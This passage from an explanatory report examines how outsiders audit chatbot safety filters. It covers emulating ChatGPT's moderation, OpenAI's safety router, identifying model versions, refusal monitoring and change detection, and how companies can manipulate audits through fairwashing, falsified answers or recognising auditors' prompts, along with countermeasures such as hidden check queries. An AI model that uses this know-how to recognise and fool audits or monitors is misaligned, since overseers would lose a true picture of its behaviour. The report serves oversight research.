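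Anthropic lifts Mythos's safeguards only in some areas, so comparing it with Fable reveals nothing about the safeguards they share. For Fable 5, Anthropic also planned to give some biologists a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones. Someone with access to all three versions could have studied the safeguards separately, but few independent auditors would qualify.

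### ChatGPT and the moderation endpoint

Researchers who can't see a product's structure sometimes build a substitute from parts they can access. Dai and colleagues emulated ChatGPT by combining a GPT model with OpenAI's moderation endpoint, the free tool that scores text. Based on earlier research, including the television audit, they assumed that ChatGPT would withhold a page if the model refused to repeat it or the endpoint flagged it.

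The results depend heavily on this assumption. GPT-5 refused 1.2 percent of the Wikipedia pages and the endpoint flagged 2.4 percent, so the emulated block rate is 2.4 percent if the endpoint flagged every page that GPT-5 refused and 3.6 percent if there was no overlap. The endpoint flagged at least two-thirds of the pages that the emulated ChatGPT withheld, and at least half were pages that GPT-5 didn't refuse. If the real ChatGPT doesn't block what the endpoint flags, it wouldn't withhold the pages that only the endpoint flagged.

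The emulation could also be wrong about which topics ChatGPT restricts. The category the emulation blocked most frequently was sensitive topics in China, but GPT-5 refused only 0.4 percent of those pages, and the endpoint flagged 5.2 percent, mostly for violence.

There are good reasons to doubt that ChatGPT has only these two parts. The blocked names had already revealed a component that affected the website but not the API. The developer who complained about a Portuguese message found that the endpoint flagged it and ChatGPT did not. GPT-5's error codes suggest that even the supposedly bare model had its own filter. Dai and colleagues therefore overstate their result when they write that their approach "replicates ChatGPT's content moderation architecture".

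Testing this assumption directly would take fairly little effort. Given the two rates, the endpoint must have flagged at least 37 or so of the pages that GPT-5 repeated. Someone could ask the ChatGPT website to repeat those pages. If it did, the endpoint could not be blocking everything it flags. If it refused, the assumption would gain some support, though another filter might have stopped the same pages.

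### Rerouted conversations

In September 2025, users uncovered another part of ChatGPT, a router that can move sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to a different model. lex-au's *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* gives a timeline. On September 2, OpenAI published a post about routing conversations that showed signs of acute distress. On September 27, an investigation posted on X used telemetry (data that software records about its own operation) to show that ChatGPT was sending some prompts to a model called "gpt-5-chat-safety".

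Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed the next day that OpenAI was testing a "new safety routing system". He said the system made its decision separately for each message (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025).

Users had noticed changes in GPT-4o's replies, but a change in tone could not have revealed the router, because OpenAI might equally have retrained GPT-4o or given it a new system prompt. The telemetry was much stronger evidence because it contained the name of another model, which in effect gave users a small amount of access behind the interface.

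A model's name reveals little about its design. The Decoder reports that users had identified "gpt-5-chat-safety" as a separate variant, but Turley's statement does not mention it. The variant could have had its own weights or been GPT-5 with stricter instructions. The telemetry also did not show which words or signs of distress caused a switch.

Turley added that users could find out which model was active by asking ChatGPT. Its answer can be more reliable than its theories about David Mayer, if OpenAI gives the model the correct information. A notice from the product itself is better evidence. In *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth* (2025), a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user quotes the company's description of a "Used GPT-5" note that sometimes appears under a rerouted reply.

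### Lessons from Chinese censorship

Researchers had faced the same problem with censorship in China. Lipphardt and colleagues cite work by the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, that uncovered more than 60,000 censorship rules on platforms accessible from China. Rules are easier for outsiders to recover than components. If a platform always blocks a combination of words, a researcher can find that out by testing, without knowing whether the platform uses a word list or some other method.

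King, Pan and Roberts (2014), in *Reverse-Engineering Censorship in China*, combined outside testing with an inspection of the censorship system itself. For the tests, they opened accounts on many Chinese social media sites, submitted texts at random and recorded which ones the censors blocked or removed. Posts about events that could lead to collective action were much more likely to be censored, while criticism of the government and its leaders often stayed up. The tests gave strong evidence about what the censors targeted, but not about the tools they used.

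The researchers created their own social media site to learn about the censorship tools. They hired Chinese companies to install the same censorship technology that existing sites used, then studied the software and its documentation and questioned customer support. They also interviewed confidential sources. They learned how a site could censor its users, which they could not have learned by posting more messages.

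Chatbot auditors can do something similar with guard models whose weights are public, such as Meta's Llama Guard. They can run one in front of an open model and record which kinds of error messages, delays and interrupted answers each arrangement produces. This would help them judge whether a clue distinguishes one design from another. To learn which design OpenAI or Anthropic uses, they would still need the company to confirm it or give them access to the system.

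## Identifying which version of the system was tested

An auditor has to say which system a finding describes. Services such as ChatGPT and Claude run in many configurations at once, and the one a person reaches depends on the interface, the account's age group and history, the country and the date. If a second auditor repeats a test and gets a different result, the first may have made a mistake, or the two may have tested different systems.

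A company can change a model without changing its name. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o excessively agreeable, and OpenAI withdrew it within four days. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) points out that researchers who had tested GPT-4o days earlier could not know whether their findings still applied. Requests sent to the same model name can also reach different systems at the same time. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites infrastructure faults at Anthropic that degraded some of Claude's answers for weeks in 2025 before anyone detected them. At their peak, the faults affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, so most people who tried to reproduce a strange answer would have reached a server without the fault.

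### A disputed election test

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI products, including ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. The testers asked common questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions about 63 close races. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that 13.9 percent of October's answers about how to vote were inaccurate or outdated. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

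Anthropic objected that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had found comparable results on the website (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*).

Anthropic's objection limits what the API results describe, but it does not make them false. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) mentions that Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. If that answer came through the API, it proves a failure there, and a voter could get the same error from another company's app that runs on Claude. Anthropic's own website might still have given the right deadlines.

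The testers were right to check the website, but the strength of that check depends on how many answers they compared. Suppose Claude got a third of its answers wrong on both interfaces, and the testers checked 100 independent answers from each. The margin of error for the difference would be about 13 percentage points, so the results could look comparable even if the website were noticeably better. With 1,000 answers from each, the margin would be about 4 points.

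Claude may also have changed during the test. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), published on October 14, describes work to strengthen Claude's election safeguards. The next day, Newsradio 600 KOGO's *Anthropic To Add Voter Data To Claude AI Before Midterms* (2026) reported that Claude would get state-specific voting details from Democracy Works. An average for October could therefore mix answers from before and after an improvement. If Anthropic added the data only to its own app, a tester using the API would not have seen the improvement.

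The choice of interface matters even more for the test's findings about unanswered questions. Gardner reports that 32 percent of Spanish voting questions led to "a refusal, an error or no answer", compared with 14 percent for the same questions in English. A refusal by the model would probably appear on the website too, but an API error might have nothing to do with what a Spanish-speaking voter sees there.

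Companies have objected before that an audit tested the wrong version of their system, so auditors should expect it. When researchers tested five models on election questions in 2024, Meta told Quartz that they had "analyzed the wrong Meta product", because Llama 2 was for developers and not the public. The researchers acknowledged in the Las Vegas Sun that developer interfaces don't always give the same answers as chatbot websites. Measured differences between the two make the objection plausible, but auditors can largely answer it in advance by sending the same questions through both on the same days.

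Publishing or reporting a finding can itself lead a company to change the system. AlgorithmWatch, a European advocacy group, made use of this in a 2024 audit of answers about German state elections. It told Microsoft, Google and OpenAI what it had found about the September 1 elections in Thuringia and Saxony, then checked whether their systems' answers had changed by the September 22 election in Brandenburg. Only Microsoft's had changed. The questions about Brandenburg might have been easier or harder than the earlier ones, but that should have affected all three companies. The comparison suggests that Microsoft changed something, though not necessarily because of the audit.

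OpenAI's stricter rules for minors create a similar problem. Suppose a tester registers as a 14-year-old and ChatGPT gives an answer that those rules forbid. The rules may have failed, or OpenAI's age prediction may have classed the tester as an adult, so the rules never applied. Either failure would worry a parent, but OpenAI would have to fix a different part of the system in each case.

The tester can often distinguish a failure to recognize a teenager from a weakness in the rules for teenagers by adding a control question, one that ChatGPT reliably answers for adults and reliably declines for known teenagers. If the test account gets an answer to that question too, OpenAI is probably treating the account as an adult's, and the report should describe a failure to recognize a teenager.

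### What a stable reference would require

Ordinary software rarely causes disputes over which version was tested. A security report can name the program's version, such as 1.4.2, or give a hash, a short code calculated from the program's contents. Anyone with a copy of the program can calculate its hash and check whether the report applies to it.

Ristea and Mavroudis define what an AI service would need to match this. An identifier i, such as a model name, leads to a configuration s by some process of resolution r. The configuration includes the weights, system prompts, safety filters, settings and hardware. The reference is stable over a context C, such as a period, a country or a group of users, if

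r(i; c) = s for every observation c in C

Everyone who uses the name within that context must reach the same configuration. Otherwise, a finding may be correct about the system the auditor tested, but nobody can tell from the name whether they have reached that system again.

One of OpenAI's older developer interfaces returns a "system fingerprint", a code that is supposed to identify the configuration behind each answer. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these codes between March 11 and May 10, 2026, for six model names, four of which include a date and are supposed to refer to fixed versions. They sent the same prompt from the same account every time, in batches of 100, with a fixed random seed and a temperature of 0.

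| Model | Date in the name | Share of answers with the most common fingerprint | Different fingerprints |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 13, 2024 | 18.8% | 37 |
| GPT-4o | November 20, 2024 | 14.8% | 77 |
| GPT-4o | None | 10.4% | 137 |
| GPT-4o | August 6, 2024 | 10.2% | 129 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 14, 2025 | 8.4% | 163 |
| GPT-4.1 | None | 7.2% | 223 |

None of the six names was stable by this measure. An auditor who recorded a fingerprint in March could not expect to see it again in May or even in the next answer.

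The 223 codes don't show that GPT-4.1 behaved in 223 different ways, because OpenAI has not explained exactly what the codes cover, and Ristea and Mavroudis analyzed the codes, not the answers. If a model ran on ten groups of servers, and each group got a new code every week for maintenance reasons, it would produce about 90 codes in two months without any change that a user could notice. The study also used one American account, so it can't show how much configurations differ between countries or kinds of user.

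The fingerprints give some information about which version was tested. The plain name gpt-4o shared 121 of its 137 codes with gpt-4o-2024-08-06 and none with the other two dated versions. This fits OpenAI's documentation, which listed the August version as the one the plain name pointed to at the time. But OpenAI has deprecated the fingerprint and left it out of its newer interface, so auditors are losing even this clue.

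### AI Watchman

Auditors who can't identify a system's configuration can still look for changes in its behavior. Dai and colleagues designed AI Watchman, a refusal monitor, for this purpose. It uses 3,121 Wikipedia pages covering 421 topics in 52 categories, with up to ten pages per topic. About every two weeks, it sends the pages again, searches the replies for refusal phrases, and publishes the results on a website. It uses the same version of each page every time, so later edits to Wikipedia can't affect the results.

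GPT-4.1 had the highest average refusal rate, 3.9 percent, and GPT-5 the lowest, 1.2 percent. However, 69.8 percent of GPT-4.1's refusals gave the length of the text as a reason, compared with 5.2 percent of GPT-5's. Without those refusals, the rates would be about 1.2 percent for GPT-4.1 and 1.1 percent for GPT-5. If length did cause those refusals, almost the whole difference arose because GPT-4.1 more often refused to copy long texts, which has little to do with safety. But the stated reasons are unreliable, so the subject of the text may have caused some of those refusals.

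An incomplete run can also be mistaken for a change in the model. DeepSeek refused about 2.5 percent of the English pages in each of its first five runs, then 4.7 percent on August 29, 2025. That run covered only 1,480 of the usual 3,774 items (a page counts as more than one item if it falls under several topics). DeepSeek refused 69 of them, fewer than the 96 it had refused in the previous full run. The higher rate probably came from the choice of pages.

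By contrast, OpenAI's moderation endpoint flagged either 89 or 90 items in all nine complete runs between late June and early September. The test texts can therefore give almost identical results across runs of a system that has not changed.

### The jumps on Israel and abortion

GPT-4.1's refusal rate for the topic "Israel Global Image" rose from 20 percent on August 18, 2025 to 60 percent on September 1. Neither GPT-5 nor the moderation endpoint showed such a rise. The topic has ten pages, so GPT-4.1 would have gone from refusing two to refusing six. The 20 percent figure is uncertain because the August 18 run covered only 2,650 items and may have left out some of the ten pages.

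Chance could produce a jump of this size if the pages were borderline. If GPT-4.1 always had a 40 percent chance of refusing each of ten pages, the number of refusals would rise by four or more between two runs about 5 percent of the time. We would expect one such jump by chance if only about 20 of the 421 topics were this unsteady. Most pages are much steadier than that, so a real change is still plausible, but Dai and colleagues do not report repeated tests of the Israel pages that could show whether the change was real.

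The jump in refusals on abortion involved even fewer pages. GPT-5 refused none of the pages in this category at first, but on September 2 it refused two (20 percent), "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". The following week, GPT-4.1's refusals reached three pages (30 percent).

Here the researchers did check. They sent four pages to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each.

| Page | Earlier results | Explicit refusals in 100 reruns |
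|---|---|---|
| History of abortion | Regularly refused | 100 |
| Abortion | Newly refused | 88 |
| Anti-abortion movements | Not refused | 75 |
| Skilled worker (a control) | Not refused | 0 |

The other 12 replies for "Abortion" were soft refusals. These results rule out a rare accident as the reason GPT-4.1 had refused that page. They don't directly show that anything had changed, because nobody had sent the page 100 times in August.

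The earlier runs help fill this gap. If GPT-4.1 had always had an 88 percent chance of explicitly refusing "Abortion", the chance that it would not do so in either of the two previous complete runs would be only about 1.4 percent (0.12 × 0.12). For "Anti-abortion movements", the chance is about 6 percent. The researchers chose the "Abortion" page because its result had changed and the other because it had not been refused, so these figures somewhat overstate how certain a change is. Still, they support the researchers' cautious conclusion that GPT-4.1's abortion refusals "did likely increase". The paper reports no such reruns for GPT-5.

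The evidence about causes is far weaker. Dai and colleagues note that the rise on Israel coincided with news about ceasefire talks in Gaza, and the rise on abortion with a Texas bill against people who distribute abortion medication. They suggest political pressure as a possible cause but acknowledge that they are speculating. With 52 categories of social issues, almost any jump will coincide with something in the news.

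Other facts fit a political explanation poorly. The Texas bill passed on September 3, a day after GPT-5's recorded jump. A round of queries takes about ten days, and the researchers date each reply by when its batch finished, so some replies may be older than their dates suggest. It is also unclear why OpenAI, if it was responding to pressure over Israel, would have tightened GPT-4.1 and not its newer model, GPT-5. Dai and colleagues suggest that OpenAI might test changes on one model at a time. This is possible, but it would explain almost any pattern.

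A general tightening of the rules on medical instructions is at least as plausible an explanation for GPT-5's refusals as a more political one. Its refusals of the two abortion pages mentioned "potentially dangerous procedural details" and "detailed medical instructions or dosages". An auditor could test this explanation by sending pages about other drugs and procedures. If GPT-5 had started refusing those too, the change was probably not aimed at abortion.

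AI Watchman can also miss a change when a chatbot stops refusing openly. In February 2025, DeepSeek refused to repeat a text about Taiwan in English, Chinese, Spanish and French, but answered in Russian. By April, it no longer refused in English but replaced the text with a statement that Taiwan is an "inalienable part of China". The researchers leave such replies out of their refusal rates, so their graphs would show the chatbot becoming less restrictive.

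AI Watchman does not send every page several times, mainly because of cost. One run cost about $10 for DeepSeek in both languages, $55 for GPT-4.1 and $150 to $210 for GPT-5. Weekly runs for a year would cost between $11,180 and $14,300, and Dai and colleagues estimate that repeating them enough to calculate error margins could multiply this by 100. Repeating only some pages would be cheaper. Ten reruns of the 194 items that GPT-4.1 refused on September 1 would take 1,940 requests, about half as many as a full run. This would have confirmed most new refusals quickly but missed "Anti-abortion movements".

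### How change detectors work

Other researchers have developed much cheaper ways to detect that a model has changed. Almost any change to a model slightly alters its answers to everything, so these tests don't need questions about sensitive topics.

One method uses probabilities that some APIs reveal. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and it calculates a probability for every possible next token. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest of these probabilities. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitor them as follows:

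1. Send the single letter "x" several times, ask for one token in reply, and record the log probabilities of the leading candidates.
2. Do the same on a later date.
3. Average each candidate's log probability on each date, take the absolute difference between the two averages, and average these differences over all candidates. Call the result S.
4. Mix the results from both dates, split them at random into two groups, and calculate S again. Repeat this many times. If random splits rarely produce an S as large as the real one, the model has probably changed.

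The averaging is necessary because the probabilities vary slightly with the hardware and the other requests the server is handling, even when the model stays the same.

Log probabilities can reveal an update with few queries because a probability contains much more information than a word. Suppose an update lowers the chance that the reply begins with "It" from 60 to 55 percent. An auditor with only the replies would need about 1,500 from before the update and 1,500 from after it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change. An auditor with the log probabilities might need only a few, because the value for "It" would move from about −0.51 to −0.60.

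Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on 290 altered versions of five open models. Its AUC was 0.915, which means that a comparison across a real change produced a higher S than a comparison of the same model with itself 91.5 percent of the time. It could often detect a single step of additional training. Hourly checks of a model at GPT-4.1's prices would cost about 14 cents a year, against $146 and $332 for two methods that rely on the replies alone. But only 23 percent of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, returned log probabilities. (An endpoint is one company's version of one model.)

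An AUC of 0.915 isn't good enough for an automatic alarm. With 8,760 hourly tests a year, even a 1 percent false alarm rate would produce about 88 false alarms for each endpoint. The researchers monitored 189 real endpoints for more than four months, and to limit false alarms they counted a change only if S was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also large in absolute terms. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights, but don't know how many were real. Lambda and Nebius, two of the hosting companies they contacted, declined to give details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply.

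For the many APIs that don't return token probabilities, Chauvin and colleagues later developed a method based on border inputs, which are prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely next token. At temperature 0 a model should always output the most likely token, but when two are nearly tied, tiny variations on the server can change which one it outputs. A small change to the model will usually break the tie, and the API will then return the same token every time.

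To find border inputs, the auditor sends many very short prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those that get more than one answer. The auditor then sends each border input 50 times to measure how often each answer appears, and later sends it a few more times to see whether both answers still occur.

A single border input would cause too many false alarms. If two answers are equally likely, three requests will all get the same one a quarter of the time, even if nothing has changed. With five independent border inputs, this would happen for all five only about one time in 1,000, but it would happen every time after a change that broke every tie. The researchers therefore used five prompts and averaged the differences between the old and new frequencies. This gave an AUC of 0.9 for about $2.20 a year. The best competing method that used only replies reached 0.88 and cost $67.

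They then monitored 53 commercial endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. In one case, the hosting company Together AI had publicly noted that it was redirecting requests for one model from the company Mistral to a different one. A customer who didn't read that note would have kept using the old name and received answers from a model twice the size.

The third method compares whole samples of short replies. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, send a fixed set of ordinary prompts, making 800 requests in all, and convert each reply into a list of numbers that represents its content. For each prompt, they then calculate

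energy distance = 2 × average distance between old and new replies − average distance among old replies − average distance among new replies

If nothing has changed, old replies differ from new ones about as much as replies within each group differ from one another, and the result is close to zero. The researchers add up the distances for all the prompts and use random splits, as in the first method, to judge whether the total is too large to be due to chance. They also combine the evidence from successive fingerprints before declaring a change. Without this, hourly tests at the usual 5 percent level would raise more than one false alarm a day on average.

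In controlled tests, this method detected a different model, a new version, different software and a compressed copy of the same model at the next fingerprint. A small change in temperature, from 0.7 to 0.6, took 18 fingerprints to detect. Leshin and colleagues don't give a yearly cost, but hourly fingerprints would require about 7 million short requests per endpoint a year. Unlike border inputs, this method can use the same prompts for every model, and they remain useful after a change.

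### Whether the filter changed

An alarm from any of these detectors means that something about the service has changed, but the filter may be unchanged. Leshin and colleagues flagged a change at the hosting company Parasail in December 2025, and the company confirmed that it had moved to another hardware provider after a machine failed. That alarm is useful to a developer who needs identical output, but it is not evidence that the model had started to refuse different requests.

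The detectors can also miss a change that affects only the filter. If a company lowers the threshold of a separate guard model, the main model will give the same probabilities for the letter "x" as before. A single letter should not trigger the guard model, so the detector registers no change while the block rate on sensitive topics rises.

The results for OpenAI's models illustrate how much different kinds of evidence can disagree. Chauvin and colleagues found no changes on any of OpenAI's 19 endpoints in 2025. Those endpoints included gpt-4o-2024-08-06, the version for which Ristea and Mavroudis counted 129 fingerprints the following spring. The dates differ, but many of those fingerprints probably reflected maintenance that hardly affected the answers.

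AI Watchman's monitoring apparently also covered GPT-4.1 around the time Dai and colleagues saw its refusals rise. Several explanations could reconcile the two findings. The change may have been too small to pass the strict test for an alarm, or it may have affected only sensitive texts. AI Watchman also sent its requests through OpenAI's discounted batch service, which could have run a different configuration. Part of the rise may also have been chance. Without a stable reference, outsiders can't even establish that the two teams were testing the same GPT-4.1.

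Auditors could test the filter more directly by applying the idea of border inputs to blocking. The best prompts are those that the system currently blocks about half the time. Suppose each request gets a noisy score and the company lowers its blocking threshold by half a standard deviation of that noise. The block rate for a prompt at 50 percent would rise to about 69 percent, and auditors would usually detect that with 100 runs before the change and 100 after. For a prompt at 0.1 percent, the rate would rise only to about 0.5 percent, which they would almost certainly miss with the same number of runs. "Skilled worker", which was refused in none of 100 runs, would be a poor choice for detecting a stricter filter, and "History of abortion", which was refused in all 100, could not reveal one at all.

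A monitoring study could send 20 such borderline prompts 100 times each on every date and also run a cheap detector that uses harmless text. The borderline prompts would take 2,000 requests per date, far fewer than a complete run of AI Watchman. Together, the two results would narrow down what had happened, provided the company did not give the auditor special treatment.

| | Borderline block rates steady | Borderline block rates moved |
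|---|---|---|
| Detector silent | No sign of a change | A change in a separate filter, or in the rules for the account, is the likeliest explanation |
| Detector raises an alarm | Probably new hardware, software or a model update that left blocking alone | Probably a model update that affected refusals, though a filter may have changed too |

The borderline prompts need to cover many subjects, because a company may tighten its rules on medicine without changing those on violence. The auditor should also use several accounts, since sending 2,000 borderline requests from one account could change how the company treats that account.

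## Audits the company can manipulate, and what deeper access adds

A company that recognizes an auditor's account can give it different outputs from those that ordinary users get. This is called audit manipulation, or fairwashing when the aim is to make a biased system look fair. It can make almost any audit result unreliable, because block rates, matched pairs and change detectors all depend on the auditor seeing what other users see. Chatbot companies have the technical means to do this, since OpenAI already applies different rules to different kinds of account.

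### Why one source is not enough

Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, prove that an auditor with a single source of answers cannot detect a company that serves compliant ones. They imagine a regulator who sends a set of queries, Q, to an interface that the company has built for audits. The regulator calculates a measure μ, such as the ratio of two groups' acceptance rates, and passes the company if μ is at least τ. The company, whose real system is h, can then do the following:

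1. Calculate μ(h, Q), the result that its real system would get.
2. If μ(h, Q) ≥ τ, return the real answers and pass.
3. If not, find other answers, h′, for which μ(h′, Q) ≥ τ, and return those.

If no answers to the regulator's queries could pass, every company would fail, so the audit could not tell good systems from bad ones. Otherwise, the regulator receives passing answers and cannot tell from them which system produced them. Sending more queries doesn't help, because the company can falsify those answers too.

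It may not have to falsify many. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, calculate the minimum for an audit that compares two groups:

answers to change ≥ (real gap − permitted gap) × queries about the smaller group

Suppose a regulator sends a chatbot 400 harmless requests, half about Christians and half about Muslims, and permits a gap of up to 2 percentage points in block rates. The chatbot normally blocks 12 percent of the requests about Christians and 24 percent of those about Muslims. To pass, the company needs to change (0.12 − 0.02) × 200 = 20 answers, or 5 percent of the total, which it could do by answering 20 of the 48 requests about Muslims that the chatbot would normally block. To hide a gap one point above the limit, it would need to change two answers.

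### Whether the proof applies to chatbots

The proof assumes that the company recognizes the auditor's queries, knows what the auditor will measure, and controls the interface. All three assumptions hold when a regulator announces an audit and uses a dedicated interface.

A covert test of the public product, such as the GAO's, is meant to keep the company from recognizing the auditor. The company still controls its website, but if it can't tell the investigators from other customers, it can improve their results only by improving everyone's.

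Companies can sometimes recognize covert auditors. Twitch and TikTok banned researchers' accounts, and an account that sends thousands of sensitive prompts to a chatbot website will also stand out. A company can also recognize prompts that an auditor has already published. It could, for example, exempt AI Watchman's fixed set of Wikipedia pages from its filters. Publishing prompts makes an audit easier to repeat but also easier to cheat, so auditors should hold some back and write new ones for each round.

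Companies can usually guess what an auditor is measuring, since an auditor who asks for bomb-making instructions is presumably checking whether the chatbot refuses. The guess is less useful when the audit also measures over-blocking, because a stricter filter for suspected auditors would hide failures but block more harmless requests. To do well on both measures, the company would need a more accurate filter, perhaps a slow guard model that costs too much to run for all users.

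Most of this theory concerns fairness audits of classifiers that make yes-or-no decisions, such as on loans or job applications. It carries over easily to comparisons of block rates, because a block is also a yes-or-no outcome. Manipulation is mainly a reason to doubt results that favor the company, such as a low failure rate or equal treatment of two groups. A company might falsify answers to hide failures but has little reason to invent them, so a documented harmful answer still counts as proof of a failure even if the company manipulated the rest of the audit.

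### Checking against a second source

Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and their coauthors propose comparing some of the answers a company officially gives an auditor with a source the company can't tailor to the auditor, such as its public website. They tested this in a simulation where a simple model predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The model gave women favorable predictions at 24 percent of the men's rate, below the required 80 percent. The simulated company hid this by turning 32 percent of the unfavorable predictions about women into favorable ones. Limited to 750 queries in total, the auditor cross-checked 127 answers and detected the manipulation 70 percent of the time.

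The two sources did not match perfectly even when the company was honest. The official interface had a field for gender and the public one did not, so the auditor inferred gender from first names, which was right 94.2 percent of the time. The auditor therefore counted the mismatches and accused the company only if there were more than an honest company would produce in 95 percent of audits. If the company falsifies a share γ of the answers and the matching method is right with probability a, then

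mismatch rate = γ × a + (1 − γ) × (1 − a)

With γ = 0.32 and a = 0.942, the formula gives a mismatch rate of 34 percent, or about 43 mismatches in 127 checks, compared with about 7 for an honest company. Those totals should be easy to tell apart, so the formula predicts almost certain detection, not a 70 percent chance. The falsified answers concerned only women, which may explain part of the difference. The 70 percent figure is best treated as a rough illustration.

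An auditor with special API access to a chatbot could send some of the same prompts to the website from ordinary accounts and compare the answers. Some mismatches would be innocent, because the two interfaces differ for legitimate reasons and chatbots don't always give the same answer twice. The auditor has to measure this normal disagreement independently. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues also prove that if the company supplies the estimate, it can choose one high enough to hide its manipulation. For example, a company that falsified 30 percent of its answers could claim that its API and website disagree that often anyway.

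An auditor might instead test the company on a private set of examples with known answers, and suspect manipulation if the company gets too many wrong. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) study this approach in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*. It can work in fairness audits because a company that equalizes two groups' results often has to give some wrong answers. The examples must stay secret, because a company that knows them can choose answers that look both fair and accurate.

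This remedy does not suit filters well, because a company that hides a filter's failures gives the auditor more correct answers. If the company secretly refuses every bomb-making request in the audit, its record will match the auditor's list of correct answers perfectly. The list can't show how the filter handles other people's requests, which is what the auditor needs to know.

### Hidden check queries

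An auditor can also mix in queries whose real outcomes are already known, perhaps from earlier tests of the public product. If the company changes one of these answers, the auditor will notice. In the formula given by Godinot, Azogagh and their coauthors,

probability of detection = 1 − (1 − q × m/n)^k

where n is the number of queries in the audit, m is the number of falsified answers, k is the number of hidden checks, and q is the probability that a check is indistinguishable from an ordinary query. If the company can't spot any of the checks (q = 1), falsifies 5 percent of its answers and faces 50 checks, the probability is

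1 − (1 − 0.05)^50 ≈ 0.92

or 92 percent. It falls to 87 percent if q is 0.8, and to 40 percent if there are only ten checks. A company that changes just two of 400 answers would escape 50 checks 78 percent of the time.

Well-chosen checks work much better than random ones. In the example with 400 requests, the company falsified answers only among the 48 requests about Muslims that it would normally block. If the auditor already knows that five of those 48 are blocked on the public website, there is about a 94 percent chance that the company changed at least one of them. Those five checks would be slightly more effective than 50 random ones.

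The formula assumes that an honest company's system always gives the same answer to the same prompt, but chatbots often don't. Suppose each of 50 checks is a prompt that the website blocks 95 percent of the time. An honest company would have a 92 percent chance of answering at least one of them during the audit, the same rate at which the checks would catch the cheating company above. Auditors of chatbots therefore need checks with very stable outcomes, such as the abortion page that GPT-4.1 refused 100 times out of 100. They should also compare the number of mismatches with the number normally expected, instead of treating a single mismatch as proof of cheating.

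### Hiding which answers the auditor reads

Godinot, Azogagh and their coauthors also designed a protocol that hides which answers the auditor checks. The auditor and the company agree on a large list of queries, and the company records its answers to all of them. The auditor then reads a random sample using private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for looking up database entries without revealing which ones. A version of the method also stops the company from changing its answers after it has committed to them. To be confident of passing, a dishonest company has to falsify answers across the whole list, which gives the auditor more chances to catch it with hidden checks.

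They calculated the benefit for three datasets, assuming that the company wanted to hide half of its unfairness. In a dataset about criminal defendants, with race as the protected feature, the company would have to falsify 156 answers instead of 39. Fifty hidden checks would detect this 90 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent in an ordinary audit. In a dataset of hate speech, where the smaller group made up 8 percent of the list, detection rose from 1.5 to 2.8 percent. The protocol therefore offers little protection for small groups unless the auditor includes more queries about them.

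Using the protocol on a chatbot would be harder. The researchers tested it with yes-or-no outputs, so a chatbot company would have to store whole replies or decide for itself which ones count as blocks. The company could also run a special filter over the entire list, and the auditor would still need hidden checks through the public product to detect this. Because the company has to take part, the protocol is useful to a regulator with legal powers but not to a journalist.

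A company could also answer honestly during an audit and change its system afterward. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, assume that the company must keep giving the same answers to the audited queries, since the auditor could send them again. This would constrain a company with a very simple filter. For example, if the filter blocks everything above a certain number of swear words, an audit that finds that number determines every other decision too. But a company whose model is flexible enough to fit any data could keep all the audited answers and change all the others.

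They prove that no method of choosing queries protects the auditor against such a model better than random sampling. In their experiments on models for tables of data, more flexible models were easier to manipulate in this way. They did not test chatbots, but language models are extremely flexible, so the problem is probably at least as serious for chatbots. The obvious defense is for the auditor to return without warning and send new prompts.

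### Discrepancies on real platforms

In the current version of their paper, Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and their coauthors write that fairwashing is "not theoretical". They cite significant discrepancies that researchers found between TikTok's official research API and its public interface during the 2024 European Parliament elections. These show that the API was an unreliable guide to what users saw. But the paper gives no evidence that TikTok intended to mislead anyone, and a badly maintained database could produce the same discrepancies. They also mention inconsistencies in Meta's advertising, but the study they cite is about the emergency changes to Facebook's news feed, not ads.

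Other cases also look more like mistakes than deception. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues mention inconsistencies in data that Meta gave to academics through the Social Science One project. The later paper on oblivious audits cites the same episode as an example of errors in shared data.

A case involving Meta's Ad Library offers much stronger evidence of intent. Godinot and colleagues recount a 2025 Reuters report that Meta monitored the keywords and celebrity names Japanese regulators searched for when investigating scam ads, then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the ads it found. Meta was evidently trying to change what the regulators would see, since it removed ads from their search results without introducing a general check on advertisers.

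Meta really did delete those ads, so this was not manipulation in the strict sense. The regulators' searches returned accurate results but gave them a misleading impression of the platform. A chatbot company could do something similar by correcting how its filter handles the prompts in a published audit and leaving the rest of the filter unchanged. Cross-checks and hidden queries would not reveal this, because the company would be giving everyone the same answers. To detect it, the auditor would have to test similar prompts that the company had not seen.

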